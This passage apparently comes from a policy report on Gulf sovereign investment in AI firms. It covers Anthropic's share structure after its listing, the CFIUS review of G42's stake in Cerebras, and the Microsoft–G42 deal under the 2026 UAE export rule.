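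The refusal was thus narrower than Semafor later suggested when it said Anthropic had at first ruled out money from the region. It also cannot have been a rule against money from autocracies, since the UAE is one.

In July 2025, WIRED obtained a message in which Amodei told his staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. He estimated that the Middle East had $100bn or more to invest and wrote that staying at the frontier would be "substantially harder" without it (The Decoder, *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*). He expected the decision to enrich "dictators", which he called a real downside, but he thought a company could hardly run on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success.

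Amodei distinguished between taking money from authoritarian governments and giving them the AI supply chain. According to Liberal.gr's *Anthropic*, a Greek account of WIRED's report, he thought handing over the supply chain was dangerous because such governments could use it to gain military dominance or leverage over democracies. He wanted a limited, "purely financial" investment, which he hoped would keep outside investors from gaining leverage over Anthropic. Anthropic spokesman Christopher Nulty told WIRED that the company had always believed the supply chain should be on American soil, and that it wanted to share AI's benefits and serve the Middle East commercially.

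The distinction is sound but limited. A shareholder has much less to withdraw than a host government, but Amodei acknowledged that an investor who may take part in the next round has "some soft power" (quoted in The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*), because the company has a reason to keep that investor friendly.

His case for taking the money is in tension with his case that taking it was harmless. The more Anthropic needed Gulf capital to stay at the frontier, the more an investor could have asked for in return for further funding. If Anthropic could easily have raised the money elsewhere, the investors had little soft power, but Anthropic also had little reason to accept money from autocracies. His argument is strongest when the money is useful but no single investor is essential.

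Later events put Anthropic close to that position. QIA joined the $13bn round that September. It regarded large language models as infrastructure, like cloud services or mobile networks, according to a person familiar with the deal quoted in Semafor's *Qatar invests in Anthropic's record $13B funding round* (2025). Amodei met MGX in October during a tour of the region. Anthropic originally hoped to raise $10bn in the next round. ServerNews reports that it increased its target to $20bn once it had more interest than it could use. It finally raised $30bn. GIC and Coatue, an American investment firm, led the round, and MGX was among the other main investors, according to Combs's *Abu Dhabi's MGX participates in Anthropic's $30 billion Series G funding* (2026). Having raised three times what it first wanted, Anthropic could have done without almost any one investor.

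### What a share in Anthropic can do

Anthropic filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026. In October it published its prospectus, the document a company must issue before selling shares to the public. Anthropic's five classes of shares separate ownership from control. The table draws on NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* and International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

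| Class | Holders | Votes | Financial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | public investors and others | one per share, together 49.9% on most matters | yes |
| N | mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | none, except where the law requires | yes |
| F | one share, for the seven co-founders jointly | 50.1% on most matters | no |
| T | the Long-Term Benefit Trust | elects and removes most of the directors | no |
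| E | employees other than the founders | a few special matters | no |

A fund that owns 2% of Anthropic's Class A shares has about 1% of the votes on an ordinary matter. Even if every other Class A shareholder voted with it, they would have only 49.9% and would lose if the founders voted together. Buying more shares would not help, because the founders' percentage of the votes stays the same even when Anthropic issues new shares, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. Each founder owns only about 1.4% of the company, according to The National's *How Anthropic co-founders and investors are expected to make billions* (2026), so their control comes almost entirely from the special share.

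Shareholders have even less say over who sits on the board. The trust, which has places for five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, picks the majority of the directors. The trustees cannot dismiss Amodei directly, but they can replace directors who refuse to do so. The blogger thezvi concluded after reading the prospectus closely that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. That would move power towards the founders and away from outside investors.

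A Class A holder's vote counts for more in two unusual situations. The seven founders have one vote each on how to use their joint share. If they cannot reach a majority, the share's votes generally follow the split among Class A voters, so our 2% holder would have 2% of the vote. The founders' share also lapses if fewer than three of them remain for 90 days in a row and another 450 days pass. Even then, the trust would normally keep its power to appoint most directors. The board would also divide into three groups serving three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, so an investor could not replace the whole board at one meeting.

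This protection is recent. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares seven drafts of the prospectus and shows that the first had no founders' share, which Anthropic added in a later amendment. Without it, outside shareholders would have had twice the voting power on ordinary matters, though the trust would still have chosen most of the board. The structure also leaves a lot of power with seven people, and it keeps out foreign investors whether they want to weaken safety work or strengthen it.

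Board seats have depended more on when a shareholder invested than on how much. Spark Capital, an American venture firm, led a $450m round in 2023 and gained board representation, according to *From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic* (2026). Spark had put in $75m, and The Business Times describes it as the only venture firm known to have a director at Anthropic. Singapore's GIC invested about sixty times as much and is not known to have a seat. Spark invested when Anthropic was small and needed backers. By the time the Gulf funds invested, investors were competing to get in.

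MGX and QIA have not disclosed which class of shares they bought privately. The shares MGX bought in the listing must be Class A, the only class Anthropic offered to the public. Seven technology companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, agreed to buy $26bn of non-voting Class N shares in a separate sale, and no Gulf fund was among them, according to The Tribune's *Google, Nvidia, Microsoft among seven firms committing USD 26 billion to Anthropic* (2026). But the difference between Class A and Class N hardly matters for a shareholder with a few per cent.

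It is also undisclosed whether either fund has information rights, which are contractual rights to see non-public material. This matters more than the undisclosed share class. Private investors often negotiate for access to accounts and forecasts, though these rights usually end when the company goes public. They would rarely cover model weights or training methods, but early knowledge of a developer's chip orders or launch dates would still interest an intelligence service. The United States also considers such rights when it screens foreign investment.

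### Whether the listing ended the soft power

At the end of June 2026, Anthropic had $112.4bn in cash and $19.3bn in short-term investments, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*. Together these equalled 93% of the $141.1bn it had raised in its history. The listing and the sale to technology companies brought in $107.3bn more, about $2bn of which went to the founders for their own shares. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* that investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were available, so if MGX had not bought shares, somebody else would have bought its allocation at the same price.

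In the terms used earlier, *L*, the loss MGX could threaten by withholding money, was close to zero in November 2026.

Anthropic's spending commitments could increase the Gulf funds' leverage again. By the end of September, the company had committed to about $895bn of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Spread evenly over ten years, that is about $90bn a year. Third-quarter revenue was $17bn, or $68bn at an annual rate, and the company made a small operating loss. If its reserves had not changed since June, the new money would have brought them to almost $240bn, a little over a quarter of its commitments. Anthropic can cover the rest from sales if they keep growing at roughly their recent pace. Otherwise it will need more capital, because using less compute would not release it from most of its large cloud contracts.

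A listed company that needs capital can borrow or sell shares to thousands of investors, so a refusal from one fund matters little while investors are willing to buy. It would matter more in a severe slump in AI shares, because the Gulf funds are among the few investors that can supply $10bn within weeks when most others are selling. Arab sovereign funds played a similar role in the 2008 financial crisis, when they put money into Western banks. The political reaction was strong enough that Abu Dhabi published an open letter promising never to use its funds as tools of foreign policy.

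Even in a slump, the Gulf funds would face competition from Anthropic's suppliers. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110bn with Amazon and about $114.5bn with Google, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, which gives both suppliers a strong reason to keep it solvent. Amazon had already agreed to invest up to $20bn more, and Google had committed up to $40bn in all. The prospect of future funding would therefore give the Gulf funds soft power only if Anthropic couldn't raise money on the stock market and its suppliers were unable or unwilling to help. That could happen if the same slump hit the suppliers, but it leaves the funds much less opportunity for influence than they had in July 2025.

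Amazon and Google have more leverage over Anthropic than any fund does. They own non-voting shares, but they also provide its compute, resell Claude and compete with it, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* describes. Cloud marketplaces run by partners such as these account for about 48% of Anthropic's revenue. Either company could seriously harm Anthropic without voting rights, so a government that wanted to influence Anthropic would do better to pressure Amazon than to buy shares.

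The listing also created a new possible threat, a sudden sale. A 2% stake was worth about $35bn at the first day's close. Selling it quickly would push down the share price, make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money, and anger its staff, most of whom hold more than $1m of stock. But MGX would permanently give up part of its profit by selling at a lower price, and the damage to Anthropic would probably be temporary, because other investors would buy the cheaper shares if they thought the business was sound.

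### Why the same stake means more at OpenAI

OpenAI remains private and does not plan to list before 2027. Its losses grew in the second quarter of 2026, while Anthropic made a small operating profit, so OpenAI is more likely to need another large private round. MGX has joined at least six OpenAI financings and is an obvious candidate to invest again. It should have more soft power at OpenAI than at Anthropic, even if its percentage stake is no larger.

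The UAE is also tied to OpenAI through G42, which is working with the company on a one-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Tahnoon chairs both MGX and G42, so a developer that fell out with him could lose an investor and a data centre host at once. Clayton and colleagues consider combined threats of this kind stronger than the same threats made separately. Anthropic has accepted Gulf investment but not Gulf data centres, which is roughly the distinction Amodei made in 2025.

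MGX is also a landlord through Aligned Data Centers, a large American operator that it bought with partners in a deal worth an estimated $40bn. As an owner, it could make rents or renewals difficult for tenants, but it has to obey local courts, and the UAE has no police powers in Texas. Owning a data centre therefore gives a state much less power over it than having it on its own territory.

The merger with SpaceX has reduced whatever leverage Gulf investors had over xAI. SpaceX raised $85.7bn in its listing and has growing income from leasing out computing capacity, so it can fund xAI itself if a state fund declines to.

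Gulf money might also speed up AI development. The four private rounds MGX joined in 2026 raised $237bn. According to NDTV, the firm plans to invest around $10bn a year. If it had put a full year's budget into those rounds, it would have supplied about 4% of the money. With investment doubling yearly, an extra 4% lets the companies reach a given level of spending about three weeks sooner, or much less than that if other investors would have stepped in, as the February round suggests. MGX also backs three rivals, so its money has less effect on which of them is ahead than if it all went to one.

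### How sovereign funds have behaved

According to Roll's review of the literature, some researchers think the fear of political investing is exaggerated because there is little empirical evidence for it. They add that Gulf rulers have reason to keep their funds financially passive. Using a fund for foreign policy would reduce its returns, and the rulers need those returns to pay for the welfare benefits that help keep them in power.

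Roll accepts that direct proof of political use is hard to find, but questions whether a record of seeking profit rules it out later. He also doubts the value of the Santiago Principles, a voluntary 2008 code under which the funds promised to keep strategy separate from day-to-day management, because in the Gulf the same people are often in charge of both.

The clearest political uses of Gulf money have involved governments, and often did not involve shares. In 2016, Saudi Arabia threatened to sell US government bonds and other assets if Congress passed a law weakening the legal immunity of foreign states. Congress passed it anyway, and the United States could easily find other buyers for its bonds. Egypt, by contrast, had nobody else to turn to when ADQ agreed a $35bn deal for land on its Mediterranean coast. The deal probably saved the Egyptian government from insolvency, and many observers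 regarded it as a rescue more than an investment.

Qatar's experience suggests a less visible kind of influence. When Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Bahrain and Egypt blockaded it from 2017 to 2021, QIA transferred at least $20bn to the finance ministry to steady the economy. Roll reports a widespread belief that its investments abroad also helped turn European governments and the United States against the blockade. Governments and companies that had benefited from Qatar's money had their own reasons to take its side, so it did not have to threaten anyone.

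In AI, influence of this kind would probably show up in lobbying. A developer with Gulf shareholders might argue for more chip exports to the Gulf or avoid criticising surveillance there. Anthropic's record does not clearly show this. In 2025, while it was looking for Gulf money, it defended strict controls on chip exports, which annoyed Nvidia and Microsoft. In its May 2026 policy paper, it warned about authoritarian AI but concentrated on China and did not mention its Emirati shareholder. Anthropic may have been avoiding offence to an investor, but it could just as well have focused on China because no other authoritarian state has developers near the frontier.

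State funds have shaped company decisions where they hold large stakes or are open about their aims. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund can influence strategy at Uber and the carmaker Lucid, and its gaming subsidiary reportedly has a say in the content of games. Norway, a democracy, has one of the better-documented activist funds, which openly presses companies on social and environmental standards. But these examples are weak evidence of how much influence a fund would have with 1% to 3% of a company whose founders have a guaranteed majority.

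### The critics and the replies

In June 2026, The Intercept argued that Anthropic, which calls for democracies to lead in AI, should not be part-owned by Abu Dhabi, where there are no political parties or free press and dissidents face torture. Freedom House, a US think tank that rates political rights, gives the UAE 18 points out of 100. The Intercept also linked Tahnoon, through his security post and G42, to the hacking and surveillance of dissidents. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, said the shareholding suggested that Anthropic's anti-authoritarian arguments were cynical rather than sincere.

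Anthropic declined to comment on the article, and MGX did not respond. Amodei had anticipated the accusation in his 2025 message, calling it a "Comms Headache" and attributing it to commentators who did not understand the substance. MGX's public statements have been supportive. After the May round, it said it was glad to support Anthropic's "continued investment in safety and interpretability research", according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's MGX touts participation in Anthropic's $65bn Series H funding* (2026).

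Much of the criticism concerns Anthropic's sincerity. The charge of inconsistency has some force, because Amodei argued that democracies should set the terms for powerful AI and then took money from undemocratic states. But Anthropic's sincerity doesn't determine how much influence its investors have. The Intercept itself thought the UAE's stake was probably small and its influence limited, and the voting rules in the prospectus support that judgement.

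The critics' argument about the money itself is stronger. Amodei conceded that the investment would enrich autocrats, and within a few months of the February round it had enriched them by about $20bn on paper. Roll notes that even an investment that brings a state only profit adds to its power, because the state can spend the proceeds on whatever it likes, including surveillance. The $20bn is small beside the $3.5tn held by the five largest Saudi, Qatari and Emirati funds, so it gives the UAE little that it could not already afford. To turn the profit into its own AI capability, Abu Dhabi would still need advanced chips, and it needs Washington's permission to get them.

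## Cerebras and G42: how investment screening judged a stake

The US government can also object to a foreign shareholding itself. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investments in American businesses for national security risks. In 2024 it reviewed a plan by G42, the Abu Dhabi AI company that Tahnoon chairs, to buy more shares in the chip maker Cerebras. The shares would have given G42 a minority of the votes. But G42 was also by far Cerebras's largest customer, which gave it much more leverage over the company than the shares would have.

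Cerebras, a Californian company, makes each of its chips from an entire silicon wafer, so a chip is about the size of a dinner plate. It competes with Nvidia, selling complete computers built around these chips and renting out time on its own machines.

### What G42 owned and what it bought

G42 acquired about 1% of Cerebras in 2021, through an affiliate, for $40m. It later agreed to buy another 22.9m shares for $335m, according to EnterpriseAM. That is $14.63 a share, almost exactly what other investors paid in the summer of 2024. The purchase would have taken G42's stake above 5%, according to Constellation Research's *Cerebras Systems preps IPO*. G42 also had an option to buy more shares at a 17.5% discount. Daloopa, a financial data company, reported that the option depended on milestones and gave G42 a reason to keep buying chips.

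When Cerebras first filed for a stock listing in September 2024, the *Risk Factors* chapter of its prospectus disclosed that G42 and its affiliates accounted for 83% of revenue in 2023 and 87% in the first half of 2024. The Next Platform's *Cerebras Needs Wall Street To Expand Beyond One Core Customer* pointed out that sales to everyone else had been falling in 2023 before G42 stepped in. In May 2024, G42 committed to $1.43bn of purchases, about 18 times Cerebras's total revenue for 2023.

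A break with G42 in mid-2024 would therefore have cost Cerebras most of its revenue when it was already losing money, so *L*, as defined earlier, was very large. The probability *p* that G42 would leave was lower, because it would have needed to find other chips and would have broken its own purchase commitment. But a dominant customer also has milder options, such as delaying an order, bargaining over the price, or asking for engineers and early access to new designs. Nobody has reported G42 making demands of this kind for political ends.

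### How CFIUS decides

The Treasury chairs CFIUS, whose other members include the departments of Justice, Commerce, Defense, State and Energy, according to Latham & Watkins' *CFIUS Booklet Key Questions Answered* (2025). The committee must first establish that it has jurisdiction. Mayer Brown's *Navigating Complexities for Tech General Counsels* (2024) lists the grounds for jurisdiction, two of which matter for a company like Cerebras.

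CFIUS can review any deal that could give a foreign investor control of an American business. The regulations define control as the power, used or not, to decide important matters at the company. That power can come from votes, board seats, a contract or some other arrangement. Control requires no minimum stake, but the rules exempt investors who hold 10% or less of the votes purely as a passive investment.

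A lower threshold applies to companies that deal in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. CFIUS can review even a very small stake in one of these companies if it brings a board or observer seat, access to non-public technical information (financial information doesn't count), or a say in substantive decisions beyond voting the shares. So CFIUS can review a 1% stake that comes with a right to see chip designs, but not a passive 9% stake whose holder sees only the accounts.

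Most filings are voluntary. Companies file because CFIUS can otherwise review a deal years after it closes, and the President can order the investor to sell. A state-backed investor must file if a foreign government holds at least 49% of the votes in the investor and the investor is acquiring at least 25% of the votes in a sensitive company. This rule applies to few of the Gulf's AI investments. MGX's stake in Anthropic, for example, is far below 25%. A separate rule requires filing for some investments in companies that would need an export licence to share their technology with the investor.

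Once a case is open, the committee has 45 days for a review and usually another 45 for an investigation. It considers whether the investor has the intent and ability to do harm, how exposed the business is, and how serious the result would be. If it finds a risk, it can negotiate a mitigation agreement, which might bar the investor from technical information or require a government-approved security officer. If no agreement would be enough, it can recommend that the President block or unwind the deal. A mitigation agreement can address only risks that arise from the investment under review, so the committee has difficulty addressing a dependence that already exists through sales.

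The Treasury wants to speed up this process for investors it already knows. It announced a Known Investor Program in May 2025 and asked for comments on a detailed proposal in February 2026, according to Sidley's *U.S. Treasury Publishes Its Proposal for a “Fast Track” CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026). Investors would supply information about themselves in advance and receive faster reviews. To qualify, they would need a history of dealing with CFIUS, a clean compliance record and limited ties to adversary countries, as Hughes Hubbard's *CFIUS Seeks Public Input on Proposed Known Investor Program* explains.

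These criteria suit large state funds that invest in America often and have avoided close ties to China. But they concern the investor's character and connections, and a well-behaved investor can still gain leverage over a company that has no other source of money or sales. CSIS's *Foreign Investment Attraction and CFIUS* points out that an adversary can also gain influence through investment from an allied country. CFIUS once flagged a German-registered company's bid for another German-registered company because the buyer belonged to a Chinese investment firm and the target had operations in the United States.

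### How the review ended

Cerebras and G42 voluntarily notified CFIUS of the sale of voting shares to G42, according to NBC Miami. They then changed the deal to give G42 non-voting shares, and Cerebras said it no longer needed a review. This follows from the rules, because non-voting shares do not in themselves give control, and they also fall below the lower threshold for review if they come without a board seat or a right to technical information.

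In late March 2025, the national security review was still holding up the listing, according to a Reuters report in CP24's *Cerebras IPO further delayed as US national security review drags on* (2025). CFIUS was concerned about G42's past relationship with the Chinese company Huawei, which G42 had already agreed to end in a security agreement with the US government. On 31 March, Cerebras announced that it had resolved "all open issues" with CFIUS, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chipmaker Cerebras Says US Signs Off on UAE Tie Ahead of IPO* (2025). CFIUS keeps its proceedings confidential, so the public account of the outcome comes from Cerebras.

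Cerebras still didn't list for more than a year. It raised $1.1bn privately at a valuation of $8.1bn and withdrew its application days later, in October 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Computing, Chip Startup Cerebras Withdraws IPO Registration* (2025). It filed again in April 2026 and listed in May at $185 a share, raising $5.55bn. Circuit's *Cerebras raises $5.5B ahead of Nasdaq debut in landmark IPO* valued the company at about $40bn. The Information valued it at $56bn, counting all outstanding options, grants and warrants.

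It is unclear whether G42 still owns any of Cerebras. In December 2025, Semafor's *Abu Dhabi-based G42 taps out of Cerebras* (2025) reported that Cerebras no longer listed G42 as an investor, but Circuit wrote in May 2026 that G42 stood to make a large paper profit on its 2021 purchase. The final prospectus names only shareholders with more than 5%, so it doesn't rule out a smaller stake. It does show that G42 did not hold the 22.9m shares it had once agreed to buy, which would have been worth $4.2bn at the listing price. Those shares would have made G42 the largest shareholder on the list, ahead of the fund manager Fidelity with 20.4m.

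Another investor with Abu Dhabi connections, the investment firm Alpha Wave, does appear on the list, and its funds hold 6.5% of Cerebras's votes. Alpha Wave and Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment manager, jointly own the general partner of the largest of these funds, which holds about 4% of the company. According to the prospectus, Alpha Wave's chairman, Richard Gerson, may control the votes attached to the firm's shares, so Lunate may have little say over them. Even so, Lunate is indirectly linked to a larger block of shares than G42 bought in 2021.

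### What happened to the revenue

In its final prospectus, Cerebras (2026) reported that G42's share of its revenue had fallen from 85% in 2024 to 24% in 2025. The company was still dependent on G42 and a related customer, however. Another 62% of its 2025 revenue came from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), a state university in Abu Dhabi named after the UAE's president. The university and G42 count as related parties under accounting rules.

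| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $78.7m | $290.3m | $510.0m |
| G42 | 83% | 85% | 24% |
| MBZUAI | no separate figure | no separate figure | 62% |
| Remaining customers | 17% | 15% | 14% |

In the year CFIUS closed the case, the two Abu Dhabi customers together bought about $439m from Cerebras, 86% of its sales. G42 had bought $247m the year before. At the end of 2025, the university owed 77.9% of the money Cerebras's customers had yet to pay. The change to non-voting shares had removed a possible vote of about 10% but had not changed Cerebras's dependence on Abu Dhabi's orders.

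To judge what the UAE's government could do, it makes sense to add up all the customers it could instruct. The two customers might still act separately, because a university and a technology company have different needs, and the accounting label does not prove that one person directs both.

A new customer is more likely than any regulator to end Cerebras's dependence on its Abu Dhabi customers. In December 2025, OpenAI signed a contract for 750 megawatts of computing capacity, which Cerebras values at more than $20bn. Cerebras expects to install the capacity in parts between 2026 and 2028, each with a term of three or four years. Spread over six years, $20bn would be about $3.3bn a year, more than seven times what the Abu Dhabi customers paid in 2025. Little of that money had arrived by the middle of 2026. Sacra's *Cerebras* puts second-quarter revenue at $180.1m and does not divide it by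 customer.

Cerebras has thus replaced one dominant customer with another, and OpenAI's terms show how much power a company can obtain without votes. OpenAI lent Cerebras $1bn. It can cancel the contract if Cerebras delivers too late, and Cerebras might then have to repay the loan at once. The contract also bars Cerebras from selling certain products to some of OpenAI's competitors. OpenAI also received the right to buy 33.4m shares for almost nothing, which would be worth $6.2bn at the listing price. It earns most of them in stages as Cerebras supplies more capacity. All are non-voting, the same kind of shares that made G42's purchase acceptable.

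OpenAI is an American company, so CFIUS has no reason to examine this contract. If a foreign state company had signed it, CFIUS might have argued that the restrictions gave that company control by contract. But if the deal had not included shares, it would have been hard to call it an investment, even though a long-term supply contract can include nearly all the same restrictions.

The listing also made Cerebras harder to threaten. It raised about $5.4bn after costs, or roughly 12 years of Abu Dhabi's purchases at the 2025 rate, which is enough for the company to survive losing a customer while it looks for others. The CFIUS review may have prolonged Cerebras's dependence on Abu Dhabi by delaying its first attempt to list. But the review cannot have caused the whole delay, because Cerebras chose to withdraw that attempt six months after the case closed.

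The leverage over Cerebras in 2024 probably added little to catastrophic risk. Cerebras did not develop frontier models, and developers could buy chips from Nvidia instead. The OpenAI contract changes this, because a customer that could disrupt Cerebras could now disrupt part of OpenAI's service. But it also makes Cerebras less dependent on Abu Dhabi's orders.

### Whether British or European rules would catch more

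Under the UK's National Security and Investment Act 2021, investors in 17 sensitive sectors, including AI and computing hardware, must notify the government before they go above 25% of a company's shares or votes. Because the Act counts shares as well as votes, an investor could not avoid this requirement by taking non-voting shares. Below that level, ministers can still call in a purchase that gives the investor material influence over the company's policy, alone or together with its other rights. They could argue that a 10% shareholder who also buys 85% of a company's output has such influence. That makes the British law better suited to a case like Cerebras, but it still requires an acquisition, so it does not cover a customer that has no stake and acquires none.

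The EU's revised screening regulation, which the Council and Parliament agreed on in December 2025, requires every member state to screen foreign investments in the most sensitive fields, including AI and semiconductors. It covers investments that let the investor take an effective part in managing or controlling a company, so it excludes purely financial holdings. National governments make the final decisions, and their thresholds differ. Germany generally reviews purchases of 20% or more of the votes in AI and chip companies, and can review smaller purchases if the investor also gets board seats, vetoes or special access to information. A stake like G42's, with no votes and no such rights, would probably not be screened.

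### The defence of a narrow test

One advantage of a test based on votes, board seats and access to information is that companies can apply it themselves. Lawyers can read a shareholder agreement and say with some confidence whether CFIUS has jurisdiction, and the parties can change the terms if it does, as Cerebras and G42 did. They still had to wait months, which suggests that the process is less predictable than the rules, but a vaguer test would have made it even less predictable.

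Revenue from foreign customers would be much harder to police than foreign ownership. Customers' shares of sales change every quarter, and a young company often starts with one large buyer. If CFIUS could intervene whenever a foreign customer became important, it would have to monitor thousands of ordinary trading relationships, and American companies would lose sales to competitors whose customers faced no such review. Companies also have good reason to find more customers on their own, and Cerebras found another without a government order.

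Disclosure is a less burdensome way to deal with part of the problem. Companies listed in the United States must report when a single customer provides 10% or more of their revenue, and outsiders learned how much Cerebras relied on G42 only because Cerebras applied to list. A private AI developer can have an equally dominant customer without the public knowing.

The remaining argument is that export controls cover the most dangerous things a customer could obtain. Since October 2023, Cerebras has needed a licence to ship its advanced systems to the UAE, whoever owns its shares. Through licensing, the US government can limit where the chips go and attach conditions, which affects a foreign state's AI capability more directly than limiting its voting rights in the company.

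However, the licence requirement left a large gap in this case, because G42 could buy machines, keep them in the United States and use them from abroad. According to *Risk Factors*, every system that G42 had bought or ordered by September 2024 was in the United States or due to go there, so none needed an export licence. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that cloud providers verify their foreign customers and report those training large models with potential for cyberattacks, but reporting the training would not have stopped it.

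Keeping the machines in the United States limited what Abu Dhabi could do with them, because American authorities could enter the building and G42 could not remove the chips. Machines installed abroad lack that protection. Semafor reported in December 2025 that Cerebras was planning to install up to 40 megawatts of computing power in Abu Dhabi, which requires the US government's permission.

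## Microsoft, G42 and the 2026 export rule for the UAE

G42 needed US permission on a much larger scale, because it wanted to fill its own data centres in Abu Dhabi with Nvidia's best chips. From 2023 it made concessions to get that permission. In July 2026 the Commerce Department let it buy the chips without a licence until April 2027.

### G42's Chinese ties

Critics in Washington feared that China might obtain chips from the UAE or use them remotely through the cloud, as Fortune (2025) reported. G42 had given them grounds for concern by buying servers and other equipment for its data centres from Huawei, which is on a US blacklist. In December 2023, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company would phase out its purchases of Huawei hardware, according to Fortune (2023).

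*American National Security for Sale*, a partisan June 2026 staff report from Senate Banking Democrats, makes more serious allegations. It cites a Financial Times report that intelligence officials under President Biden believed China had used technology from G42 to improve its missiles. The intelligence behind this claim is not public. The staff report also accuses G42 of hiding its remaining Chinese ties by moving its holdings in China to a new investment firm. Lunate, the Abu Dhabi manager with an indirect link to Cerebras, took over G42's China fund. Because the fund stayed in Abu Dhabi, the transfer did more to distance G42 from China than to distance the UAE from China.

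### What Microsoft bought

In April 2024, Microsoft (2024) announced that it would invest $1.5bn in G42 for a minority stake, but did not give the size of the stake. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board, and G42 would move its data platform and other essential systems to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

The deal came with an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which despite its name is a contract between Microsoft and G42, written in close consultation with the American and Emirati governments. Chavez (2025), in *U.S. AI Statecraft*, notes that nobody has published the text, so its terms are known only from Microsoft's statements and press reports. G42 must check who its customers are and exclude Chinese entities. A joint committee is meant to review compliance every quarter, and Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London, outside the Emirati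 courts.

Arbitration might win Microsoft compensation, but it could not bring back a chip or a model that had already reached China. The US government also depends on Microsoft to enforce the contract, which the government did not sign, but Microsoft has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with G42.

Accounts differ on whether the deal obliged G42 to remove its Huawei equipment. The Financial Times reported at the time that G42 had agreed to the removal as part of the deal, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft invests $1.5B in UAE-based AI company G42* (2024). Chavez writes that G42 removed the equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese technology companies voluntarily, not because the assurance agreement required it. Both may be right if G42 promised the removal during the negotiations but left it out of the contract. In February 2026, Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official,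 told Congress that, to the best of his knowledge after thorough checks, G42 had cut its ties with China. No independent inspection report is public.

The government approved the first chips in September 2024, for a facility that Microsoft operates inside G42's data centres. G42 owns the building, and Microsoft runs the cloud software under the conditions of the export licence. Running the cloud gives Microsoft more power than its shares do, because it can refuse a customer or shut down the service, while its one director on G42's board can be outvoted. That power does not extend to G42's other projects, because the agreement and the licence appear to cover only the systems that Microsoft operates.

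### The 2025 framework

President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025 produced a much larger plan. The two governments agreed on a framework for AI cooperation and reportedly reached a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. G42 would get a fifth of them, and American companies operating in the UAE would get the rest. In return, the UAE promised to match the investment with spending on AI infrastructure in the United States.

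John Moolenaar, the Republican who led the House committee on China, objected that such deals needed "verifiable guardrails". Chavez expected the export licences to forbid Chinese technology and staff, require logs of how the chips were used, and give the United States a right to inspect them. The governments had not settled the detailed security terms when he wrote in October 2025.

A month later, the Commerce Department approved the first chip sale to G42 itself, equivalent in computing power to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. It required G42 to meet strict security and reporting conditions, according to Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025). G42 then agreed to build a monitoring system that would let American officials check whether anyone was using its chips in the UAE in breach of the export rules, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington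 watch its data centres*.

In Farrell and Newman's terms, the United States would gain a panopticon in addition to the chokepoint it already had. But as the Senate Democrats observe, G42 owns the system that is supposed to monitor it. American officials would need some way to confirm that the data they receive are complete, such as on-site inspections.

### What the rule of July 2026 changed

The UAE used to be in two groups of countries that face extra American export restrictions because of concerns about chemical and biological weapons and about missiles. The rule of 10 July 2026 (*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, Federal Register) removed it from both and added it to Country Group A:5, which includes Washington's closest partners in export control. The Commerce Department cited as reasons the UAE's status as a major defence partner and its support for American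 operations, including the one against Iran (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE*, 2026).

The United States formally requires a licence to export the most advanced AI chips to any country, but the Commerce Department enforces this only for certain country groups and for companies with headquarters or parents in the most restricted places. The department had enforced it for the UAE because the country was in the missile group. Removing the UAE from that group would have let every buyer there import the chips freely, so the department kept the licence requirement for the UAE specifically and exempted a list of approved recipients.

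The rule also opened a wider exemption, Strategic Trade Authorization, which covers some military items, satellites and other sensitive goods. The table shows who gets what.

| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced AI chips | Wider exemption | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | no licence | yes | none |
| G42 and its cloud company, Core42 | no licence | no | 6 April 2027 |
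| Eight listed US companies and their subsidiaries | no licence | yes | none |
| MGX | licence needed, favourable review | no | not applicable |
| Other companies, including state-owned ones | licence needed | no | not applicable |

The eight American companies are Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Other companies can apply to join the list. The Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser.

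The rule widens the exceptions to the licence requirements for exports to the UAE but does not abolish the requirements themselves, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE*. Much of the press wrongly reported that military goods, satellites and AI hardware no longer needed a licence. An unlisted Emirati company still needs one for chips, although G42 for now does not. Another law firm, Steptoe, adds that restrictions on particular uses and users apply even to approved recipients.

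The favourable treatment of MGX is a statement of intent in the rule's introduction. It does not put MGX on the approved list, and the rule gives no reason for singling out the firm.

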